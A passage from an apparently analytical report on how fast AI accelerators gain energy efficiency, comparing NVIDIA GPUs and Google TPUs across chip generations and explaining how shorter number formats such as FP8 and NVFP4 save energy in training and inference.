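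These gains came largely from cutting the power that machines use while idle, so they matter much less for AI. A laptop chip that draws 20 watts 2% of the time and 2 watts the rest of the time averages 2.36 watts. Halving its idle power cuts the average to 1.38 watts and raises typical-use efficiency 1.7-fold. For an accelerator that draws 700 watts 80% of the time and 100 watts the rest of the time, halving idle power raises typical-use efficiency by less than 2%. Koomey and Naffziger noted that the busy servers of large cloud companies were following the slower trend in peak efficiency. They also expected the gains for laptops to fade during the 2020s, once idle power became too small to matter.

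### Why accelerators can depart from the trend

*Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) re-estimated the trend using high-performance computers from 2008 to 2023. The efficiency of the best machines grew 35% a year, doubling every 2.29 years, which is slower than Koomey's original rate but slightly faster than the rate after 2000. Performance doubled every 1.85 years. If both rates describe the same machines, their power consumption grew about 7% a year. The comparison with Koomey's figures is loose because many of the most efficient supercomputers of those years used accelerators, while his original data came from general-purpose computers.

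Accelerators can improve at a different rate because the energy of a computation depends on more than the transistor:

energy per operation ≈ switches per operation × energy per switch

A new process node mainly lowers the second term, and chip designers can lower the first. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy on overhead, such as working out which instruction comes next. Horowitz and colleagues point out that specialised hardware can save time and energy by avoiding some of this work.

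The potential saving is large. *Trends in Energy Estimates for Computing in AI/Machine Learning Accelerators* (Shankar and Reuther, 2022) compared 28 accelerators from 2012 to 2022 and found that one operation took between 23,000 and 9.7 million times the energy of a single transistor switch, depending on the chip and number format. It also found that efficiency differed more between chip designs in the same year than between process technologies over the whole decade.

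Efficiency figures for accelerators are also measured differently from Koomey's. Koomey used measured power and tried to hold the unit of computation constant. Accelerator figures usually rely on rated power, and part of their rise can come from shorter number formats.

Gains from specialisation are also harder to repeat than gains from shrinking transistors were, because designers can remove a given piece of overhead only once. Accelerators could therefore outpace Koomey's law for years and then slow towards the 10 to 17% a year that new process nodes provide.

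## How fast AI chips have gained efficiency, and from what

Published estimates of how fast AI chips gain efficiency range from 26% to 72% a year, mostly because they use different number formats. The lowest estimate uses a 32-bit format that large-scale AI work now rarely needs, while the highest switches to a shorter format whenever a new chip supports one.

### The published trends in one unit

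Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) measures efficiency as peak speed divided by rated power for 43 accelerators from 2010 to 2023. In FP32, which stores each number in 32 bits, efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 3.3. It doubled slightly faster, every 2.7 years, in a much larger set of GPUs, few of them used for AI. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis covered only leading GPUs and TPUs, in 16-bit arithmetic, and found that efficiency grew about 40% a year.

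To work out when regenerating an AI image becomes cheaper than storing it, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured chips' energy per operation in *To Store or To Regenerate*. It fell by about 31% a year in FP16 and 42% a year in the shortest format each chip supports, which means efficiency multiplied by about 1.45 (1 ÷ 0.69) and 1.72 (1 ÷ 0.58) each year.

| Source | Chips | Period | Format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
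|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 AI accelerators | 2010–2023 | FP32 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | Up to 2024 | FP16 | 40% | 2 years |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data center GPUs | 2016–2024 | FP16 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data center GPUs | 2016–2024 | Shortest available | 72% | 1.3 years |

The two FP16 estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because Zheng and colleagues took their chips from Epoch AI's hardware dataset.

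FP32 performance understates the progress of AI chips because their designers use most of the silicon for shorter number formats. The most efficient chip in Epoch AI's FP32 data is NVIDIA's L40, at 0.30 trillion FLOP per joule. The H100, which AI companies were competing to buy, is about 15 times slower in FP32 than in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. It therefore performs only about 0.09 trillion FP32 operations per joule, about a third as many as the L40.

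The measured growth rate also depends on which chip comes first. Zheng and colleagues start with NVIDIA's P100 from 2016, which used 14.14 joules per trillion FP16 operations. The A100 from 2020 used 1.28 joules, and the B200 from 2024 used 0.44. Efficiency rose 11-fold in the first four years, or 82% a year, and 2.9-fold in the next four, or 31% a year. Between the P100 and the A100, NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. A chip family can gain tensor cores only once, so 31% is probably a better guide than 45% to how fast 16-bit efficiency was rising by the early 2020s.

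### Efficiency by chip generation

The table below covers NVIDIA's main data center chips since 2020. Speeds are for dense calculations, in trillion FLOP/s, and efficiency is in trillion FLOP per joule at rated power.

| Chip | Year | Rated watts | FP16 speed | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | FP16 per joule | FP8 per joule | FP4 per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 312 | – | – | 0.78 | – | – |
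| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 1.41 | 2.83 | – |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,800–2,300 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. The B200's FP8 speed comes from The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, and its FP4 speed is twice that. The B300's FP8 and FP4 speeds are rack totals from Andy Sun's notes, divided by the rack's 72 chips. Its FP16 speed is assumed to be half its FP8 speed, the usual ratio. This assumption is consistent with a 1.6-fold speed gain from the B300 to Rubin, the low end of the range that *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) attributes to NVIDIA.

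Rubin's speeds come from NVIDIA's specifications, but its power draw is less certain. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per chip in the performance comparisons in its June 2026 datasheet, while Tom's Hardware reported a final rating of 2,300 watts. It is unclear which power level the published speeds require, so the table gives efficiency at both.

In FP16, Rubin is no more efficient than the B200. It is 1.8 times as fast but has 1.8 to 2.3 times the rated power. If efficiency had grown 40% a year from the B200's 2.25 TFLOP/s per watt, it would have reached 4.4 by 2026, at least about twice Rubin's figure. Rubin's real FP16 efficiency may be somewhat better than these ratings suggest, because a chip that does relatively little work in FP16 may not draw its full rated power.

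Efficiency kept rising in the shorter number formats. In FP8, it rose by 28 to 36% a year from the H100 to Rubin, and in FP4 by 30 to 47% a year from the B200 to Rubin. For a buyer who moved from FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on Rubin, efficiency would rise by 52 to 62% a year, partly because of the change in format.

| H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|
| FP16 on both | 5–12% |
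| FP8 on both | 28–36% |
| FP8 on the H100, FP4 on Rubin | 52–62% |

NVIDIA has made these gains partly by giving up speed in formats that AI developers use less. Rubin does 250 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers (INT8), compared with nearly 2,000 trillion on the H100. In FP64, which scientific computing often needs, Rubin does 33 trillion, compared with 67 trillion on the H100. Rubin's tensor cores can also emulate FP64 at up to 200 trillion.

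Rated power has risen in every generation, and it grew by 27 to 35% a year from the H100 to Rubin. In Epoch AI's data up to 2023, FP32 speed grew 35% a year and efficiency 26%, which implies that power had been growing only about 7% a year.

Putting two processors in one package explains only some of the recent increase in power per chip. Rubin has two processors, like the B200 and B300, according to Hashrate Index. Each of Rubin's processors uses 900 to 1,150 watts, compared with 700 for the H100's single processor. If Rubin's processors are about as large as the H100's, a wafer of Rubins needs more power than a wafer of H100s, which was hardly true of the B300. Competition also encourages higher power, because buyers compare speed per chip. Tom's Hardware lists AMD's MI455X at 40,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, ahead of Rubin's 35,000.

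### Google's TPUs

Jouppi and colleagues give the longest consistent record for one family of accelerators. They report power and efficiency relative to TPU v2 rather than in watts. Their 29.3-fold rise in efficiency comes partly from the move from 16 bits to 8, so the table also gives the rise in efficiency for BF16, Google's 16-bit format.

| TPU | Year | BF16 speed, trillion FLOP/s | FP8 speed, trillion FLOP/s | Rated power per chip (v2 = 1) | Efficiency in BF16 (v2 = 1) | Efficiency in best format (v2 = 1) |
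|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 46 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | – | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | – | 1.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 459 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 29.3 |

In BF16, TPU efficiency rose 14.7-fold in eight years, or 40% a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for leading chips. Counting Ironwood in FP8 raises the annual rate to 53%. TPU v5p was no faster in 8 bits than in 16, so the full gain from the shorter format came with Ironwood. The format accounts for a factor of 2 in Ironwood's 5.6-fold improvement over v5p. The remaining factor of 2.8 is still a large gain for two years.

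Google also estimated the carbon emissions for each operation its TPUs carried out in actual use. The part from electricity equals the emissions per unit of electricity divided by measured performance per watt. This part fell about 3.7-fold from v5p to Ironwood, so measured efficiency rose about 3.7-fold if the electricity was equally clean. That is between the 2.8-fold rise in BF16 and the 5.6-fold rise in the best format, as one would expect if Google's work uses both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

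Comparing TPUs with NVIDIA's chips is harder without a figure in watts for the TPUs. The Next Web puts Ironwood's performance per watt at 2.8 times that of the H100 but does not give the number format. That ratio implies that Ironwood draws about 580 watts if both chips were measured in FP8, or about 1,170 watts if Ironwood was measured in FP8 and the H100 in FP16.

TPU 8t is Ironwood's successor for training. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that 9,600 of these chips perform 121 × 10¹⁸ FP4 operations per second, or about 12,600 trillion each, and that TPU 8t has around twice Ironwood's performance per watt. Ironwood doesn't support FP4, so part of the doubling probably comes from the shorter format. ServeTheHome adds that not all training work suits FP4 and that Google reached the twofold gain by mixing formats.

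### Where the gains came from

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), attributed a 1,000-fold rise in the speed of a single NVIDIA chip over ten years to four factors. IEEE Spectrum had named this trend "Huang's Law", after NVIDIA's founder Jensen Huang (Merritt, 2023, *Heeding Huang's Law*). In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the account to a 5,000-fold rise over 12 years, and he repeated it in a May 2026 lecture in Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026). The 2026 version still ends with the B200 and omits Rubin.

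| Source of the gain in speed | K20X to H100, ten years | K20X to B200, 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two processors in a package | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The comparison favors the newer chips. The K20X of 2012 did about 4 trillion FP32 operations per second, while the figures for the H100 (4,000 trillion) and the B200 (20,000 trillion) count 8-bit and 4-bit operations, respectively, both with sparsity. Without the factors for sparsity and shorter formats, the gain from the K20X to the H100 is about 31-fold.

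These are also gains in speed, not in speed per watt. Dally's 2024 slides give a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, a quarter of the gain in speed, so power per chip must have risen fourfold. Since the B200 draws 1,000 watts, this implies that the K20X drew about 250 watts. Using that figure for the K20X, the 1,000-fold gain in speed up to the H100 becomes a gain of about 360-fold per watt.

Not all of Dally's speed factors count as gains in efficiency. A second processor doubles both speed and power, so it doesn't improve performance per watt. The remaining factors multiply to 2,400, still about twice the stated efficiency gain of 1,250. Some of the speed that Dally credits to design and manufacturing must therefore have come with extra power. This fits the rise from about 250 watts for the K20X's processor to 500 watts for each of the B200's two processors.

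The 1,250-fold gain over 12 years comes to 81% a year. Dividing it by 32 for number formats and 2 for sparsity leaves about a 20-fold gain, or 28% a year, which is close to the 31% a year that Zheng and colleagues' figures give for FP16 from the A100 to the B200. So most of the difference between the moderate and the very high growth rates for AI chips comes from using fewer bits and skipping zeros.

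Manufacturing contributed little. Dally measured its contribution by performance per watt, and a threefold gain over 12 years is just under 10% a year. TSMC's own figures suggest a larger gain. Its advertised power savings multiply to 3.2-fold from its 16-nanometer node to its 5-nanometer node, while Dally credits only 2.5-fold to the longer step from 28 to 5 nanometers. TSMC's figures assume unchanged speed and leave out high-bandwidth memory. Dally explains in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that node names exaggerate the shrinkage. The spacing of the wires, which he thinks matters most, shrank by a factor of slightly less than three between the nodes called 28 and 4 nanometers.

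### What complex instructions save

Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to use. Dally estimates that these steps take about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a GPU, adjusted to a 45-nanometer process. The arithmetic in the simplest useful instruction, which multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third, takes only 1.5 picojoules, about a twentieth as much.

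Larger instructions spread the same 30 picojoules over more work. Around 2015, NVIDIA added an instruction that does four multiplications and four additions. In 2017, with the first tensor cores, it added one that does 64 of each, multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers and adding the result to a third block.

| Instruction (16-bit) | Operations | Arithmetic, pJ | Preparation, pJ | Total per operation, pJ | Preparation as share of total |
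|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 | 95% |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 | 83% |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 | 21% |

The total energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the first row to the last, roughly in line with Dally's factor of 12.5. The energy used for the arithmetic itself rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.86 picojoules per operation. Almost all of the saving comes from preparing fewer instructions.

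Dally's slides give the overhead of these three instructions as 2,000%, 500% and 22%. The first two figures are preparation as a percentage of arithmetic, but the 22% is close to preparation's share of the total. Calculated the same way as the first two, the third figure would be 27%, a small difference compared with the fall from 2,000%.

General-purpose processors have far more overhead to remove. Dally cites measurements of an ARM processor core that used about 250 picojoules per instruction, while adding two 16-bit numbers takes 0.032 picojoules. TPUs work on larger blocks than NVIDIA's first tensor cores. Jouppi and colleagues report that each matrix unit in TPU v2 is a 128 × 128 grid of multipliers and adders that does 32,768 operations per clock cycle.

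### Which gains can repeat

Complex instructions can raise efficiency only a little further. In the 2026 lecture, Dally put the overhead in NVIDIA's current GPUs at about 11%. Removing all of it would raise efficiency by at most 12%, compared with the 12.5-fold gain already made.

Number formats have halved three times, from 32 bits to four, and can halve only twice more before reaching one bit. NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) reports that Dally still sees room for improvement below today's FP4. However, Rubin stays at four bits.

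Sparsity can be applied to new parts of a model, but each use has its own limit. On Rubin, NVIDIA applies it to attention, the step in which a language model weighs the relevance of earlier text. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA claims this makes the operations that follow about twice as fast. For FP4 as a whole, Rubin's advertised speed rises from 35,000 trillion operations per second without sparsity to 50,000 trillion with it, a factor of 1.4 instead of the usual two.

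Extending Dally's measure, which counts operations in the shortest number format with sparsity, to Rubin shows the effect. The B200 does about 18 trillion of these operations per joule and Rubin does 22 to 28 trillion, a gain of 1.2 to 1.5 times in two years. At the average pace from 2012 to 2024, the gain would have been 3.3 times.

Chipmakers can keep adding processors to a package, but this raises power along with speed. Manufacturing can also keep improving, at roughly the 10% a year that Dally's figures imply.

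Improvements in chip design are the hardest to forecast. Jouppi and colleagues cite the "accelerator wall" argument that most gains after the first couple of generations of a specialised chip come from better transistors. They reply that TPUs have overcome it, and the BF16 figures partly support their claim. Efficiency rose 14.7-fold from TPU v2, which used a 16-nanometer process, to Ironwood. Even if Ironwood were on TSMC's N3E, the advertised savings between those nodes would explain only a 4.8-fold gain. The remaining factor of three, about 15% a year, would have to come from design, memory, packaging and other changes.

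## How arithmetic with fewer bits saves energy

Much of the past rise in AI chips' performance per watt came from storing numbers in fewer bits. Shorter numbers save energy because the chip can use smaller multipliers and move fewer bits to them. They are also less precise, so developers must find out how short the numbers can get before a model performs worse.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits after a leading 1. The chip doesn't need to store the leading 1. For example, 2.75 is 1.375 × 2¹, and 1.375 in binary is 1.011, so the mantissa is 011. A format with three or more mantissa bits stores 2.75 exactly. FP4 has only one mantissa bit, so it rounds 2.75 to 3.

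More exponent bits widen the range of numbers a format can hold, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between those numbers. In a label such as E4M3, E4 means four exponent bits and M3 means three mantissa bits.

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Largest value | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 24² = 576 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 11² = 121 |
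| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 8² = 64 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 3² = 9 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 4² = 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2² = 4 |

Google designed BF16 for its TPUs. Wang and Kanwar (2019) explain in *BFloat16* that neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the size of the mantissa. BF16 therefore keeps all eight of FP32's exponent bits and drops 16 of its 23 mantissa bits.

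### Why a short multiplication is so cheap

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas. Multiplying mantissas works like long multiplication, which multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two mantissas of n bits need n² one-bit products, so the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the mantissa width. The last column of the table gives the number of these products, including the leading 1 in the width, as the chip encyclopedia WikiChip does for the first three formats. By this rule, a BF16 multiplier should be about half the size of an FP16 multiplier and a ninth the size of an FP32 one. Wang and Kanwar give the actual ratios as about a half and an eighth.

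In 2014, the engineer Mark Horowitz published widely used estimates of the energy each operation consumes on chips made with a 45-nanometer process. Dally lists these estimates with the silicon area of each circuit.

| Operation | Energy, picojoules | Area, square micrometers |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
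| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |

Integer multiplication follows the square rule closely. An 8-bit multiplication is a quarter as wide as a 32-bit one and uses about a sixteenth of the energy. For floating-point multiplication, going from 32 to 16 bits cuts the area 4.7-fold, almost exactly as the rule predicts, but it cuts the energy only 3.4-fold. Some of the work, such as adding the exponents, doesn't shrink with the square of the mantissa's width.

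Using fewer bits saves much less energy in addition than in multiplication. The energy of an addition falls roughly in proportion to the number of bits, and AI chips usually add with more bits than they multiply with anyway, because rounding errors would otherwise build up over thousands of additions. Google's TPUs multiply in BF16 and add the products in FP32. NVIDIA's tensor cores also produce FP32 sums when they multiply 4-bit numbers.

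The energy needed to move data is also proportional to the number of bits, since each bit has to charge a wire. In Horowitz's figures, reading 32 bits from a small memory on the chip takes 5 picojoules, more than multiplying two 32-bit numbers. The next table adds up the energy of one multiplication, one addition to a 32-bit running total and reading one number from that memory.

| | Multiplication | Addition | Reading | Total, picojoules |
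|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point | 3.7 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| 16-bit floating-point | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.55 |

Going from 32-bit floating-point to 8-bit integers cuts the energy for multiplication by a factor of 18, but the total by a factor of only about six. The 8-bit row also understates the energy an FP8 chip would use, because such a chip still has to do floating-point additions, which take more energy than integer ones. However, real chips use each number they read many times, so reading accounts for a smaller share of their energy use than it does here.

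The absolute figures are old, and newer processes have not improved everything equally. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reports that between 45 and 7 nanometers, operations became 2.6 times more efficient on average, but reads from on-chip memory improved only 1.3 to 2.4 times. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), a set of reading notes on a Google paper, reports gains of 2.1 to 3.2 times for multipliers and less than two times for wires. Moving data therefore now uses a larger share of the total energy, and the saving from a shorter format is closer to proportional to the reduction in bits.

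Chip specifications fit this, since halving the bits doubles the speed of an H100 or a B200 at the same rated power, rather than quadrupling it. The gain is sometimes larger, as with Rubin, which is up to 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16 according to the specifications in *Delta-Matching* (2026). That probably reflects how much silicon NVIDIA gave each format more than the energy the arithmetic uses.

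Epoch AI compared the speeds of GPUs in several number formats with the speeds of the same GPUs in FP32. On average, the GPUs were about 8 times as fast with 16-bit tensor arithmetic, 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit integers. Epoch AI attributes only part of this speedup to using fewer bits, because chipmakers also added instructions for matrix multiplication and hardware data compression, and removed excess data buffers.

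### Sharing a scale among a block of numbers

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The numbers in a model vary far more than that, so chips store FP4 numbers in small blocks and give each block a shared scale. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16. Suppose a block contains 3.3, 1.2, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and no larger number:

1. Find the largest magnitude in the block, here 3.3.
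2. Divide it by 6, the largest FP4 value, to get a scale of 0.55.
3. Store the scale in FP8 (E4M3). The nearest values it can hold are 0.5 and 0.5625, so the scale becomes 0.5625.
4. Divide every number by the scale and round the result to the nearest FP4 value.
5. To recover the numbers, multiply the FP4 values by the scale.

| Original | Divided by 0.5625 | Stored in FP4 | Recovered (NVFP4) | Recovered (MXFP4) |
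|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 5.87 | 6 | 3.375 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 2.13 | 2 | 1.125 | 1 |
| −0.6 | −1.07 | −1 | −0.5625 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses MXFP4, one of the "MX" formats that the industry group Open Compute Project standardized. Its blocks have 32 numbers, and its scale must be a power of two, so the scale of 0.55 rounds up to 1. Rounding down to 0.5 would push 3.3 past the largest FP4 value. With a scale of 1, no number in the block is large enough to round to 4 or 6, and 0.2 becomes zero.

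NVFP4 also has a 32-bit scale for each whole table of numbers, which brings the block scales into the range FP8 can hold. The example sets this 32-bit scale to 1.

The scales add little to the energy used for multiplication. The chip first multiplies the 4-bit values of two blocks and adds the products, then applies the two block scales once to the sum. Dally reports that support for a similar method added 0.8% to the energy use of a small test chip.

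In the MX formats, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, which adds 0.25 bits per number. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share one, which adds 0.5 bits. MXFP8 thus takes 8.25 bits per number, MXFP4 takes 4.25 and NVFP4 takes 4.5, so moving from MXFP8 to NVFP4 cuts the data by a factor of 1.83 instead of two.

### What a model loses in 4-bit training

Training repeats two passes. In the forward pass, the model combines its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with activations (intermediate results) to predict the next token. In the backward pass, it calculates gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the loss, a measure of the model's error.

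The best-documented test of 4-bit training is NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in the 4-bit format NVFP4, and again in the 8-bit format FP8 for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better in mathematics but worse in coding, where it scored 56.7% against 59.5%. NVIDIA suspects that noise in the test explains the coding result.

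Simply rounding everything to four bits doesn't work. NVIDIA's models diverged early in training, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling, until it combined four measures:

- It kept about 15% of the linear layers, which do most of the model's multiplication, in BF16. Most of these were at the end of the model.
- It rounded gradients at random, in proportion to distance. A value of 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the errors average out instead of pushing in one direction.
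- It mixed groups of 16 numbers with a Hadamard transform, a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, before calculating the gradients of the weights. This spreads out an extreme value that would otherwise set the scale for its block and turn its neighbors into zeros. The multiplication cancels the mixing because both inputs go through it.
- It gave each 16 × 16 block of weights a single scale. The forward pass reads weights along rows and the backward pass along columns, so with scales for rows only, the two passes would use slightly different weights.

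Several other parts also stayed at 16 or 32 bits, including the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), the final output layer, the normalization steps and the core of attention. The master copy of the weights stayed in FP32 because training changes the weights in steps too small for FP4 to record.

The choice of 4-bit format also affects the loss. On a model with 8 billion weights, MXFP4 ended with a loss about 2.5% above BF16's, compared with 1.5% for NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more training data to match NVFP4's loss.

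Researchers had reason to doubt that such training would scale. A 2024 study of scaling laws for precision examined how a model's performance depends on its size, data and number format, testing models of up to 1.7 billion weights. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers called it the most important paper in a long time and concluded that the field had reached the limits of quantization, the conversion of numbers to shorter formats. He thought even 8-bit training was reaching its limits for large models.

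Results from 2026 contradict that forecast, at least down to four bits. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights for each token. NVIDIA trained it in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. For comparison, it copied the model at three points in the run and continued training each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies.

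That figure probably makes 4-bit training look slightly better than it is. The copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in four bits, so they may not match a model trained in BF16 from the start. The gap shrank to 0.03% in the last comparison, but both versions were diverging by then, so the small gap doesn't show that 4-bit training had caught up. The divergence doesn't count against NVFP4, because switching to BF16 did not fix it.

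Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, made the cleaner comparison, with full BF16 runs of one trillion tokens. They combined the best parts of several methods and brought the gap with BF16 below 1.2% for a model with 8 billion weights and below 0.81% for one with 30 billion. When they put every linear layer of the smaller model in four bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests are a poor guide to which method is best.

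| Source | Weights | Tokens | Compared with | Extra loss in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Just over 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
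| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | BF16 continuations | Under 0.4% |

Training in four bits still has side effects that don't appear in the loss. NVIDIA found in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) that NVFP4 training produced roughly three times as many zero-valued gradients as BF16 in a smaller model. Switching back to BF16 returned the number to normal.

Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier in four bits than training because it needs no gradients. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares models from one family in BF16 and in the 4-bit format NVFP4. On eight tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, one model's scores changed by −2.4 to +1.9 percentage points. It solved 52.2% of the tasks in the programming test SWE-Bench Verified in both formats. A less exact model could write longer answers and use up the energy it saves, but on six of the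 eight tests the NVFP4 version used no more tokens than the BF16 one.

### How much of the gain reaches real work

On a B200, 4-bit multiplication is four times as fast as 16-bit multiplication, but training as a whole speeds up much less. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a model with 4 billion weights, reports a speedup of about 20% from NVFP4 over BF16. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), training with 4-bit linear layers and partly 8-bit attention ran 11% faster than BF16 but ended with a 2.2% higher loss.

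Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured several methods with the same kind of accelerator and a model with 8 billion weights:

| Method | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed relative to BF16 | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1.00 | – |
| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's software | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| The same, with the last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
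| MXFP4 with Hu's software | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% |

The gains are smaller than fourfold partly because only some of the work is 4-bit multiplication. If a share p of the original running time becomes four times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ 4)

A 20% gain corresponds to p = 0.22, and a 1.98-fold gain to p = 0.66. Even if p were 0.9, training would be only three times as fast.

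Converting numbers also takes time. The chip has to find the largest value in each block, calculate scales, round, and arrange the results differently for the forward and backward passes. NVFP4's scale for the whole table requires an extra pass through memory. Hu got higher speed by merging these steps with the calculations around them. For small multiplications, conversion can take more time than it saves. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports cases in which 8-bit arithmetic was slower than BF16 once conversion was included. Models that divide their work among many small "experts" are the most likely to have this problem.

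Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes a broader reply to Dettmers by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level GPU software. Fu argues that developers vastly underuse the chips they have. Hu's software supports this argument, since its fastest 4-bit method ran 37% faster than NVIDIA's software on the same chip.

These are gains in speed, and energy per token falls by the same factor only if the chip's power stays the same. Making up for a higher loss also takes more training, and therefore more energy. In NVIDIA's comparison of 4-bit formats, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more data. At that rate, a gap of 1.34% would cancel the whole 1.47-fold speedup, though this is a rough extrapolation from one model.

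Developers can use less computation to fix this by finishing the run in a longer format. When NVIDIA switched its 12-billion-weight model to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the gap to FP8 closed. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of the total computation in BF16. Dory1.0-4B's developers also switched to BF16 after about 4.5 trillion of a planned 6 trillion tokens.

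### New formats spread slowly

A number format saves energy only once developers use it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format for 272 of 837 notable models released since 2008. FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models about three years after their first use and became the default within five years.

Epoch AI projected that FP8 could be standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training to follow, but NVIDIA described FP8 training as already widely adopted in September 2025. Epoch AI's projection may lag behind practice at the leading companies, because many of them no longer publish such details and new formats tend to be used first in large models. NVIDIA has a commercial interest as a chip seller, and its own models are the clearest examples of large-scale 4-bit training. If FP4 follows the earlier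 pattern, counting from the B200's release in 2024, half of new models would use it for training in 2027 or 2028.

Because of the delay and the partial speedups, headline gains overstate real ones when the new chip's figure is for shorter numbers than the old chip's. At rated power, Rubin in FP4 is 11 to 14 times as efficient as the H100 in BF16, but only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient when both use BF16.

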